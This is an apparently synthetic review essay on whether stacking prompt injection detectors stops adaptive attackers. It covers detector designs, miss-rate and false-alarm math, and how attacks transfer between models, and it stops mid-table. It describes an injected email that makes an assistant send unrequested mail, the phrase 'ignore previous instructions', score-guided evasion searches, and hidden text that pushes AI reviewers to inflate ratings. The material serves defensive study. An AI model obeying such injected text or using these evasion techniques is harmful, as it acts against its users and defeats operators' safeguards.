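# Does ensembling prompt injection detectors resist adaptive attackers?

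## What are prompt injection detectors, and what does an adaptive attacker do?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker puts text into something the model will process, such as an email, a web page or a shared document, and the text makes the model act against the intent of its user or operator. The attack works because the model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. A prompt injection detector examines an input, an output or the model's internal state and labels it as attack or benign. Many operators run several detectors and combine their verdicts into one decision. This combination is called a stack, or ensemble, and each detector in it is a member.

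*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants tried to make a simulated email assistant send mail that its user had never requested. In one successful entry, the user asks for a summary of recent messages, one of which has the subject "help needed" and comes from someone called Nate. Nate asks whether the reader remembered to send a confirmation to a certain contact, mentions that the boss is yelling at him, and writes, "Please use that cool tool you have available to you". He supplies the address and the one word to send, and promises pizza and beer. The assistant has a tool for sending email, and it sends the email he asked for. Nate's message doesn't mention ignoring previous instructions, and it looks like the many other requests in ordinary work email.

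### Injection and jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt by which the user gets a model to produce what its developer forbids, such as instructions for making a weapon. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak, but the victim in Nate's attack. In *Get my drift?*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024) write that the problem with a jailbreak is the nature of the instruction, whereas the problem with an injection is the instruction's source. In their view, a model that follows even a harmless instruction inside a document has malfunctioned, much like an operating system that executes memory reserved for data.

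Vendors differ in how they separate jailbreaks from prompt injections. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* groups jailbreaks with "direct" injections, which the user types in, and treats "indirect" injection through third-party content as a separate threat. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* classifier has a single "malicious" label for both jailbreaks and injections, while Protect AI's classifier does not detect jailbreaks, according to its *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2*.

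Much of the research on adaptive attackers concerns jailbreaks rather than prompt injections. Its methods apply well enough to injection, because both kinds of filter are neural networks that score text and both kinds of attacker search for wording that scores low. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used the same families of attack on both. But a success rate from a jailbreak study is a poor estimate of the rate for injection. A jailbreak filter can look for dangerous subject matter, which the attacker cannot entirely remove because the dangerous answer is the goal. Nate's email contains no such material, which makes injections harder to catch. Injections are also harder to refine, because the sender of a poisoned email may never learn what happened to it, while a jailbreaker reads the reply and tries again at once.

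### What goes in and what comes out

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) describes the usual arrangement as a gateway. The detector computes a score or a yes-or-no answer for each string, and the application either blocks the string or forwards it unchanged to the language model. Detectors differ mainly in how they compute the score.

The detectors that need the least compute are small text classifiers. Developers build them by fine-tuning a pretrained encoder from the BERT family, language models that represent text but don't generate it, on labelled attacks and harmless text. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. It accepts up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan each one. Protect AI's classifier takes English text and returns 0 or 1.

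Such classifiers tend to flag text because it contains certain words, so a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code could trigger a false alarm. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, wrote 339 harmless sentences containing words common in attacks, such as "ignore". None of the open-source classifiers they tried labelled more than 60% of the sentences correctly, when random guessing would get 50%. They trained their own classifier, now known as PIGuard, on 61,089 benign samples and 15,666 injections. After the first round of training, they gave it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, and recorded which ones it labelled as attacks. They then had a language model write 1,000 harmless texts using those tokens and added the texts to the training data.

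A second option is to prompt a general-purpose language model to look for attacks. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (Le, Goh and Tang, 2026) describes a judge of this kind built for Singapore's public-service chatbots. The judge is given the whole conversation and instructed to strip away any fictional or academic framing, classify the remaining request, criticise its draft verdict, and then answer "attack" or "safe" with high, medium or low confidence. A fixed table converts the answer into a score from 0 (safe, high confidence) to 1 (attack, high confidence), with low-confidence answers scoring 0.4 for safe and 0.6 for attack. Four Gemini models used as judges took 1.4 to 2 seconds per check, while the small classifiers took 0.04 seconds. An attacker could also target the judge itself with an injection, since it is a language model processing the attacker's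 text.

Probes use a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, instead of the text. TaskTracker, a probe by Abdelnabi and colleagues, records the activations at the last token after the model has processed only the user's request, and again after it has processed the request together with the outside text. A linear classifier takes the difference between the two sets of activations, and its score indicates whether the outside text has changed the task the model is about to perform. On a fixed test set, with kinds of attack absent from the training data, the probe reached an area under the ROC curve above 0.99 on six models, meaning that a randomly chosen poisoned example had a more than 99% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen clean one. The operator needs access to some model's internals, though not necessarily those of the model doing the user's work. In the email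 contest, the probe ran on Microsoft's Phi models even where the assistant was GPT-4o-mini.

The last kind of detector relies on a secret. In known-answer detection, the operator draws a random key and prompts a separate model to repeat it once while ignoring the suspect text that follows. If the model doesn't return the key, the operator concludes that an injected instruction diverted it. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) made the test more sensitive by fine-tuning the separate model to be easier to divert, alternating between optimising injections to evade detection and retraining the model on them. MELON, another defence of this type, runs an agent a second time with the user's request swapped for a hidden dummy task. A tool call that appears in both runs presumably came from the outside text, not the user. Known-answer detection and MELON both return a yes or a no.

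Defense stacks often include safeguards that are not detectors. *PISmith* (2026) classifies these as prevention. For example, an operator can repeat the user's instruction after the untrusted text, or warn the model in advance not to obey anything inside it.

### Measuring the errors

Two rates describe a detector's mistakes:

- miss rate = attacks the detector fails to flag ÷ all attacks (equal to one minus recall)
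- false positive rate = benign inputs the detector flags ÷ all benign inputs

When a detector returns a score, the operator chooses a threshold, called the operating point, that sets both the miss rate and the false positive rate. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate text. For the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues calibrated each classifier to a false positive rate below 5%. At that setting, a detector screening 10,000 harmless emails a day could still block almost 500 of them, and the model never receives a message blocked at the gateway. A miss rate means very little without the false positive rate, because any detector can reach zero misses by flagging everything.

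A detector's miss rate also depends on the attacks used to test it. Protect AI reports that its classifier had 99.74% recall on 20,000 prompts from datasets it had not trained on, a miss rate of about 0.3%. When Le and colleagues ran the classifier on their own attacks, it missed 60%. The comparison is a little unfair, because their collection relies heavily on social engineering and fictional framing, and much of it is closer to jailbreaking than to what the classifier is meant to detect. Still, the gap gives some idea of how much the miss rate depends on who chose the attacks.

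Attack success rate is the share of either attempts or attack goals that succeed, and the two rates can differ widely. In the main phase of the email contest, fewer than 1% of submissions succeeded, yet in one setting guarded by a text classifier, 60% of the teams that tried eventually succeeded. The definition of success also varies. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful if the detector doesn't flag it. The contest also required the assistant to send the right content to the right address, which is harder because wording bland enough to escape the detector may be too bland to make the model follow it.

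### Combining the verdicts

Write sᵢ for the score of member i, tᵢ for its threshold and n for the number of members. A member that answers only yes or no has a score of 1 or 0. The common rules are these:

| Rule | The stack blocks an input when |
|---|---|
| Flag-if-any | sᵢ > tᵢ for at least one i |
| Majority vote | sᵢ > tᵢ for more than n/2 of the members |
| Averaged score | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ > t, with weights wᵢ that sum to 1 |
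| Cascade (two members) | s₁ > t₁, or else s₂ > t₂, computing s₂ only if s₁ ≤ t₁ |

Suppose three members, each with a threshold of 0.5, give an email scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. Flag-if-any blocks the email, while a majority vote and an equally weighted average (0.4) both let it through. To get past flag-if-any, an attacker's email must score below every member's threshold. To get past a majority vote, it must score below at least two of the three, and under averaging a very low score from one member can offset a high score from another. Because flag-if-any is so strict, it repeats every member's false alarms, and its false positive rate can never be lower than that of its worst member.

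The cascade in the table gives the same verdicts as flag-if-any and only saves money, because the expensive judge doesn't run on inputs that a cheap check has already blocked. Splunk's *Implementing AI Guardrails* recommends this order. An operator can instead run the expensive detector only on inputs that the cheap one has flagged, so that the stack blocks when s₁ > t₁ and s₂ > t₂. This version reduces false alarms, but any input that passes the cheap detector passes the stack.

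### Static and adaptive attackers

A static attack comes from a fixed set written without reference to the defence being tested. Shire and Kim state that they test detectors this way. Their attacker draws from six types of injection, gets no feedback and revises nothing. An adaptive attacker knows the defence, or learns from its responses, and changes the attack to defeat it. Nasr and colleagues describe most such attacks as a loop in which the attacker proposes candidate texts, scores them against the defence, selects the most promising and updates the next batch accordingly. An attacker can run this loop by hand or automate it with gradients, reinforcement learning or a genetic search in which a language model writes the mutations. Someone trying to get past an email filter might begin with "ignore previous instructions", see it blocked, rewrite it as a notice from the IT department, and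 after dozens of attempts arrive at something like Nate's message.

How fast the loop runs depends on how much access the attacker has to the detector. An attacker with the full weights can run a private copy without query limits or logs, and can compute gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would change the score. Anyone can get this access to Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's classifier, because both are free to download. An attacker without the weights may still be able to submit text and see the score. If an edit lowers the score from 0.97 to 0.91, the detector still flags the text, but the attacker learns that the edit helped. An attacker who sees only a yes-or-no verdict can't tell whether an edit helped until the verdict flips, so the search takes more queries. An attacker with no access has to build the attack against a substitute detector and hope that it transfers,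 meaning that it also works on the real target.

An attacker's knowledge of a defence's design is separate from their access to it. Nasr and colleagues follow the rule from cryptography that the attacker knows how the system works, and they also assume ample computing power. Liu and colleagues give their attacker everything, including the detection model's weights, except the secret key. Contestants in LLMail-Inject knew how each defence worked and learned which of their objectives each submission had met, but the organisers withheld the system prompt, the exact name of the email tool and the assistant's replies. An attacker usually has mixed access to a stack of detectors. They may have the weights of one member, have query access to another, and receive only a single refusal from the whole stack, which does not reveal which member flagged the input.

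### Why deployers stack detectors

Stacking detectors can help because they use different evidence. A small classifier responds to wording, a judge can assess what a request means in context, and a probe measures how the text affected a model. Some known gaps are also easy to cover. For example, an operator can pair Protect AI's English-only classifier with the larger Prompt Guard 2, whose training included attacks in other languages.

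Vendors recommend combining detectors with one another and with other guardrails. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* warns that one guardrail is unlikely to be enough and advises that "using multiple, specialized guardrails together creates more resilient agents". Its example is a refund agent protected by two language-model checks, a moderation service, and simple rules such as blocklists and length limits. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a stack that Meta runs in production, which combines a scanner for insecure code, Prompt Guard 2, and a language model that audits an agent's reasoning for signs of injection. The advice is easy to accept for stock attack strings, but it holds against an adaptive attacker only to the extent that text written to evade one guardrail still triggers another.

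## When should combining detectors help?

The usual argument for combining detectors is that their miss rates multiply. If two detectors each miss one attack in ten, the pair should miss one in a hundred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the same calculation to any number of layers. The calculation is valid only if the detectors fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the probability that the other misses.

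### The joint miss rate

Take two detectors under flag-if-any. Let M₁ be 1 if the first detector misses an attack and 0 if it catches it, and let M₂ be the same for the second. The average of M₁ over many attacks is the first detector's miss rate, p₁, and the average of M₂ is p₂. An attack gets through when both are 1, so the joint miss rate is the average of M₁M₂. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, and the covariance is the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. A variable that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Therefore:

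joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) applies this identity to stacks of jailbreak defences. The identity's first term is the result of the multiplication argument, and its second corrects for failures that coincide. If each detector misses 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09. Independent detectors (ρ = 0) then miss 1% together, but at ρ = 0.4 they miss 0.01 + 0.036 = 4.6%. At ρ = 1 they miss the same attacks, so the second detector adds nothing.

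A correlation of 0.4 is realistic. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested two language-model judges of agents' actions. Each missed 10.5% of the actions it should have blocked, and 5.2% were missed by both, which works out to ρ ≈ 0.43. Even with that correlation, the pair let through only about half as many of these actions as either judge alone, so a second detector can still help.

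The formula requires both detectors to see the same input, so a researcher can't attack each one separately with different prompts and use the resulting correlation. ρ also can't reach 1 when the detectors' miss rates differ. If one detector misses 1% of attacks and the other misses 10%, ρ can't exceed about 0.3, so a correlation that looks modest can mean that the weaker detector misses everything the stronger one does. With three or more detectors, the pairwise correlations don't determine the joint miss rate, so researchers have to measure it directly.

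So far the attacker has had one attempt. If each attempt passes with probability q, and the attempts are independent of one another, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ:

| Detectors, each missing 10% | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| Two, ρ = 0.4 | 4.6% | 38% | 91% |
| Two, independent | 1% | 10% | 39% |

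Fifty emails are not many, so even the independent pair gives rather weak protection against a patient sender. The assumption about the attempts is crude, though. A classifier gives the same text the same verdict every time, and slight rewordings tend to fail together, so the table is too pessimistic about attackers who repeat themselves. It is also too optimistic about attackers who learn from failures. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a leak rate of 0.4% over 25 rounds of attack against one defence, and 3.8% when the test ran for 277 rounds. If the chance per attempt were constant, a rise like that would happen only by luck.

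### The price in false alarms

Under flag-if-any, five independent members that each flag 1% of benign inputs together flag 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. Correlation lowers this rate, to 1% if all five always flag the same harmless documents. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) gives the general result for two components: positive dependence makes it more likely that both fail and less likely that at least one fails. Choosing detectors therefore involves a trade-off, because members that use different evidence may catch different attacks but may also wrongly flag different harmless text.

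Adding up the members' separate false alarms can still understate the total. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran seven safeguards one at a time on 100 harmless prompts written as counterparts to harmful ones, and 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard. When they ran the safeguards together, 83% were refused. Some of the safeguards change the prompt or the model's response instead of just flagging it, and in combination they caused refusals that none of them caused alone.

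A fair comparison between a stack and a single detector holds the false positive rate fixed. If two members' false alarms don't overlap, each has to run at 0.5% to keep the total at 1%, which requires a higher threshold and lets more attacks through. Suppose the higher threshold raises each member's miss rate from 10% to 15%. At ρ = 0.4, the pair's miss rate then rises from 4.6% to about 7%. That is still better than the 10% of one detector at the same false positive rate, but the higher thresholds have removed more than half of the gain.

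False positives matter so much because injections are rare. If one of 10,000 documents contains an injection, a five-member stack with 99% recall and the 4.9% false positive rate above would almost certainly flag it, but would also raise about 490 false alarms. Only about 0.2% of its alarms would be real. People tend to guess a far higher figure because they overlook how rare the attacks are, an error known as the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through a similar case for a small computer network with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Recall mattered far less, since lowering it to 70% only reduced that share to 58%.

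Axelsson worried that staff would learn to ignore the alarms. He had no experiments from computer security to support this and relied on studies of operators in places like power stations and paper mills. A gateway that blocks automatically doesn't need an operator to respond to alarms, but it withholds 490 harmless documents from the assistant for each injection it stops, and whoever runs it will feel pressure to raise the thresholds.

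The true base rate depends on where the text comes from. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the Common Crawl archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, about 1 in 124,000. At that rate, the stack above would raise about 6,000 false alarms for every real one. The search looked for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", so it would have missed a message like Nate's, and the real number must be higher. The rate could be much higher in the inbox of a targeted company.

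A majority vote makes the opposite trade. The following figures are for three independent members that each miss 10% of attacks and flag 1% of benign inputs, with one injection per 10,000 documents:

| Rule | Miss rate | False positive rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 10% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Flag-if-any | 0.1% | 3% | 0.3% |
| Two of three | 2.8% | 0.03% | 25% |

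The vote looks best in the table because it beats the single detector on both kinds of error, but its low false positive rate depends on the detectors' false alarms being independent. They aren't independent if the detectors all react to the word "ignore". If the false alarms of each pair of detectors have a correlation of 0.4, the vote flags at least 0.4% of benign inputs, more than ten times the rate in the table. An adaptive attacker also needs to get past only two of the three detectors.

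### Do separately built systems fail independently?

Software engineers faced the same question decades earlier with N-version programming, in which separate teams write versions of the same program and a vote among the versions decides the output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently. They gave one specification to 27 students at two universities and told them not to discuss it. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program.

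Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Four students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. More than one student forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lie on a line. The shared faults in the preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities, so shared classes don't explain them. One explanation Knight and Leveson considered is that some parts of a problem are harder, and people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

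They cautioned that the result covered one application and did not show redundancy to be useless. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs written by AI and found that failures were correlated but redundancy still helped. At least two of the 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. Yet a two-of-three vote cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

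Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, carried this line of work over to attacks, with a pair of intrusion detectors as their example. Some security engineers objected that an attack is deliberate, so probability doesn't apply. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the defender still doesn't know what will arrive next. In their model, each particular attack x has its own probability θ_A(x) of getting past detector A and θ_B(x) of getting past detector B. Even if the detectors fail independently on every given attack, their failures on the next, unknown attack can correlate, because some attacks are hard for both:

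joint miss rate = Q_A·Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. Suppose half of all injections are crude and half are subtle, and each detector misses 1% of the crude ones and 19% of the subtle ones. Each misses 10% on average, but together they miss ½(0.01² + 0.19²) = 1.8%, not the 1% that independence would give. If detector B instead misses 19% of the crude ones and 1% of the subtle ones, the joint miss rate drops to 0.01 × 0.19 = 0.19%, about a fifth of the rate under independence.

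A designer can therefore hope for better than independence. Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing each layer to be strongest against whatever is most likely to get past the others. They expect less from building the layers separately, which was the only source of diversity in the students' programs. They also advise measuring detectors separately for each category of attack, because attackers control the mix. An attacker who sends only subtle injections gets 3.6% of them past the first pair of detectors in the example (0.19²), while the complementary pair misses 0.19% whatever the mix.

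### When the attacker chooses the text

An adaptive attacker chooses the exact wording of an attack as well as its category, but every miss rate above is an average over some fixed distribution of attacks, such as a test set. Let E be the set of effective injections, the texts that would make the model do what the attacker wants, and let Mᵢ be the set of texts that member i fails to flag. Under flag-if-any, the stack fails if some text lies in E and in every Mᵢ, and the attacker can find it. The joint miss rate measures how often attacks in a test set fall in the intersection of these sets, but not how hard it is to find a text there. An attacker who finds one can send it again to other targets.

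One of Yang's pairs, a set of fixed rules and a language-model judge, together missed 1.3% of harmful actions, close to the 1.4% expected from multiplying their individual miss rates. He warns deployers not to treat such a result as protection against an attacker who targets the cases that both members miss.

Suppose an attacker's email has six phrases, each with ten possible wordings that are equally persuasive to the model. That makes a million possible emails. If a detector misses only ten of them, its miss rate on a random sample is 0.001%, and an attacker guessing blindly would need around 90,000 attempts on average. But if the attacker can see the detector's score, and each phrase adds its own amount to that score, the attacker can vary one phrase at a time, keep the wording with the lowest score, and reach the best email after 55 queries. The number of queries this attacker needs barely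 depends on how many emails the detector misses.

A second detector makes this search harder only if phrasing that lowers one detector's score tends to raise the other's. If the same polite phrasing lowers both scores, the attacker needs almost no extra effort to get past the second detector. But the attacker may find no email that passes both if every phrase that lowers one score raises the other. Two pairs of detectors could have the same correlation on a test set and differ completely in how their scores respond to rephrasing.

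Geometry also helps explain why a small region can be close by. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) considers an image that a classifier gets right and adds random noise of standard deviation σ to each pixel value. If the classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the nearest error is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. That distance is 1.28σ when μ is 10%, 2.33σ at 1%, and 3.72σ at 0.01%, so making errors a thousand times rarer less than triples the distance to the nearest one.

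Random noise rarely reaches these errors because it spreads over thousands of directions, while an attacker can move directly toward the boundary. For a small colour image with 3,072 values, σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original, while the nearest error is only 0.23 away. Real neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula. If a stack behaved similarly, adding a second independent detector that cut the miss rate from 10% to 1% would less than double the distance to the missed region.

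This geometry is only a loose analogy for text. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues caution in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) that it isn't clear whether related theorems, under which nearby errors are inevitable, apply even to real images. Text also changes in whole words, and an edit that gets past the detector may stop the injection from working. The geometry explains how a detector can have a tiny miss rate and still be easy to attack, but we can't use it to predict how many queries a real attack will take.

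Combining detectors would stop even an attacker with perfect search if every effective injection triggered at least one detector. This may be impossible for filters that only read the prompt. Ball and Gluch (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some language models, an attacker can easily construct harmful prompts that no efficient filter can tell from benign ones. A few efficient filters, combined to flag a prompt if any one of them does, are together still an efficient filter, so adding more wouldn't help. The proof shows that such models exist, but not whether today's models are among them.

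A check on something the attack needs is more promising. If a rule lets the email assistant write only to addresses that the user has typed, the message to Nate's contact won't go out, however he phrases his request. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a deterministic output filter stopped every leak in 15,000 attacks, while a stack of defences that relied on the model's own behaviour still leaked. But each such rule blocks only one attack goal. The address rule wouldn't block a request from Nate to leave his boss's complaint out of the summary.

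## Do attacks that fool one model or detector fool others?

An attacker who can download one detector in a stack but can't query the others has to rely on transfer, hoping that whatever passes the first detector also passes the rest.

Suppose an attacker modifies their injections until 90% pass detector A, and 40% of those also pass detector B, which the attacker has never queried. Then 36% pass both. If B misses 10% of unmodified attacks, multiplying that by A's 90% miss rate would have predicted only 9%. But if B already misses 40% of unmodified attacks, the modifications gained nothing against B. A transfer rate therefore means little without the target detector's miss rate on unmodified attacks.

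### Why attacks transfer

Research on attack transfer began with image classifiers. Papernot and colleagues (2017) queried a remote classifier, trained a copy on its outputs, and found that slightly altered images that fooled the copy often fooled the original. Tramèr and colleagues found that the directions in which an image can be altered to fool one classifier overlap with those that fool another. Yanpei Liu and colleagues found that attacks transfer easily when the attacker will accept any wrong label, but rarely when the attacker needs a particular one. Getting past a detector is the easy case, because "benign" is the only wrong label for an attack. Making an assistant send a certain email to a certain address looks more like the hard case.

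Ilyas and colleagues (2019) proposed that attacks that fool one classifier also fool others because separately trained classifiers learn many of the same patterns from the data. A classifier learns whatever patterns predict the label, including faint ones that people don't notice and that a small change can reverse. To test this, they altered images until a classifier mistook them for another class, labelled them as that class, and trained a new classifier on them. The new classifier did fairly well on ordinary, correctly labelled images, so the faint patterns must carry real information about the class. Similarly, the word "ignore" predicts prompt injections well, but an attacker can easily leave it out.

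Attacks are more likely to transfer between models with overlapping training data. Nasr and colleagues point out that Protect AI's classifier, Prompt Guard and PIGuard are all built the same way, with only slight differences in training data and model size. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that readable jailbreaks transferred better than gibberish ones in its experiments, and attributes this to the readable ones targeting weaknesses that models acquire from similar datasets.

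Another explanation is that models develop similar internal representations of text, so a prompt that exploits one model's representations also exploits another's. This is compatible with the other two explanations, and researchers have measured it more directly in language models than either of them.

### Measuring similarity

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested 20 open-weight chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 0.5 and 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, which gave 10,329 prompts, and sampled ten responses to each prompt from every model. A judge model scored each response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (harmful and fully helpful). From the scores they computed two quantities:

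- strength = the mean of the ten scores
- success = the highest of the ten scores

To measure similarity, they ran 10,000 harmless prompts through each model and recorded the activations at the last token, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity of two models is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If two models agreed on 50 of the 100 neighbours of every prompt, their similarity would be 50/150, or a third. Values above 0.5 were rare. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't reflect how each model was trained to refuse.

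Angell and colleagues then used the area under the ROC curve to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one model predicted its success on another, for every pair of models. No pair of highly similar models scored low, but some dissimilar pairs also scored high, so choosing models that represent text differently does not guarantee that attacks won't transfer. The relationship between similarity and this score was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Because the score depends only on how the prompts rank, a pair still scores high if the target resists almost every prompt but its few failures are on the prompts that were strongest on the other model.

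A distillation experiment, which trains one model to imitate another's answers, gives better evidence that similarity between models causes transfer. In three pairs of models, Angell and colleagues trained a student on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions and on the student's own refusals of harmful ones. With a Gemma-2 teacher and a Qwen-2.5 student, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that were strong on the student transferred better to the teacher after the training than before, although the student had never seen how the teacher responds to harmful requests.

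### Universal suffixes since 2023

In 2023, Zou and colleagues introduced GCG, a method that uses a model's gradients to find a string of tokens, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the end. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on commercial chatbots of the time, and this result became the standard example of transfer in language models.

It has held up poorly. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Direct Prompt Injection via Activation-Guided MCMC Sampling*, adapted GCG to prompt injection, optimised suffixes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and tried them on four other models. They compared the suffixes with readable prompts that they had assembled from attacks in an online game, both before and after optimising the wording with Qwen2.5's activations as a guide. These are the success rates:

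| Attack | Qwen2.5 (source) | Qwen2 | Llama 3.1 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 59% | 21% | 7% | 6% | 0.7% |
| Readable prompts, before optimising | 58% | 61% | 44% | 37% | 23% |
| Readable prompts, after optimising | 72% | 65% | 44% | 44% | 23% |

The suffixes and the unoptimised prompts did equally well on Qwen2.5, but on the other four models the suffixes averaged 8% and the prompts 41%. Optimising the readable prompts added 14 percentage points on Qwen2.5 and only about 3 on the others. The optimiser's gains were mostly specific to the model it worked on, and most of the transfer came from the text people wrote.

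Other optimised strings have transferred more erratically. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small language model to write suffixes for injections against GPT-5-nano, then tried the suffixes on other models. With one fixed attack goal across 16 banking tasks, the suffixes succeeded 45% of the time on GPT-4o-mini but only 1.7% on Gemini-2.5-flash. In a second test, on eight combinations of task and goal from several domains, they succeeded 56% of the time on Gemini-2.5-flash and 10% on GPT-5-nano itself. Eight combinations are too few to say much about any one model, but the differences are large enough that a defender can't predict transfer to one system from a test on another. The Gemini attacks were also rather conspicuous, since the agent completed the user's own task in only 7% of those runs, compared with 50% without an attack.

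An attacker can also reuse the model that writes the attacks. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) describes an attacker model that wrote successful injections against frontier models not used in its training, including GPT-6-Luna. On the same benchmark, a generic fixed injection succeeded 3.6% of the time against one of the six targets and never against the other five. Blocking known injections may therefore not protect a defender from new ones written by the same model.

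### Transfer that runs one way

In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) placed injections in copies of six popular websites and counted how often an agent clicked the attacker's button or link. They used 35 fixed templates on 18 tasks, or 630 combinations. The injections worked on GPT-5 in 13% of these combinations and on DeepSeek-R1 in 43%. Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1.

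Part of this asymmetry arises because attacks succeed less often on GPT-5 (13%) than on DeepSeek-R1 (43%). Even if everything that fooled GPT-5 also fooled DeepSeek-R1, only 13/43, or 30%, of the injections that fooled DeepSeek-R1 could work on GPT-5. The failure correlation, ρ, removes this effect. DeepSeek-R1 fell for 88.8% of the injections that beat GPT-5, so about 11.5% of all combinations beat both models, compared with 5.6% if the failures were independent. This gives a ρ of about 0.36, close to the maximum of about 0.45 possible with these success rates. The injections that fool the stronger model are therefore nearly a subset of those that fool the weaker one.

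*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the same pattern from a public competition, where attacks that beat robust models tended to beat weaker ones too. Models from the same provider also had similar weaknesses. But competitions may exaggerate transfer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), a report on a later contest, warns that participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which explains some of the apparent transfer.

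If detectors follow this pattern, an attacker facing a stack that flags an input when any detector does should start with the strictest detector they can access. A weaker detector would then add little, except where it catches attacks the stricter one misses.

The style of the attack matters as well as the strength of the target. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, hid text in 100 conference submissions to persuade AI reviewers to rate them highly. A language model rewrote the hidden text for up to three rounds in response to the reviews, and Zhou and colleagues then tried the best version for each reviewer on the other reviewers. The average ratings, out of 10, were these:

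| Reviewer | No hidden text | Text written for Gemini-2.5-Pro | Text written for DeepSeek-Chat | Text written for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 7.03 | 10.00 | 8.82 | 9.12 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.84 | 10.00 | 9.78 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 6.77 | 5.88 | 7.96 |

The text written for DeepSeek consisted mostly of short commands to disregard earlier instructions. It got a perfect score from DeepSeek but barely changed GPT-5's rating. The text written for Gemini, which often cast the reviewer as an enthusiastic supporter of the paper, raised GPT-5's rating by a full point. Zhou and colleagues conclude that role-play transfers most broadly, but in their results the text written for GPT-5, which mostly posed as an urgent system notice, had a slightly higher average gain. So an overt command can transfer, at least from a stricter model to more compliant ones.

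### From one detector to another

A detector gives a verdict instead of following a request, so transfer between chat models is only indirect evidence about stacks. Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025), in *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails*, attacked six detectors directly. They used twelve ways of disguising the characters in a text and eight algorithms that replace or misspell influential words. For the five detectors that they tested on injections, the average share of attacks that passed was as follows:

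| Detector | Unmodified | Disguised characters | Altered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 1 | 62% | 77% | 95% |
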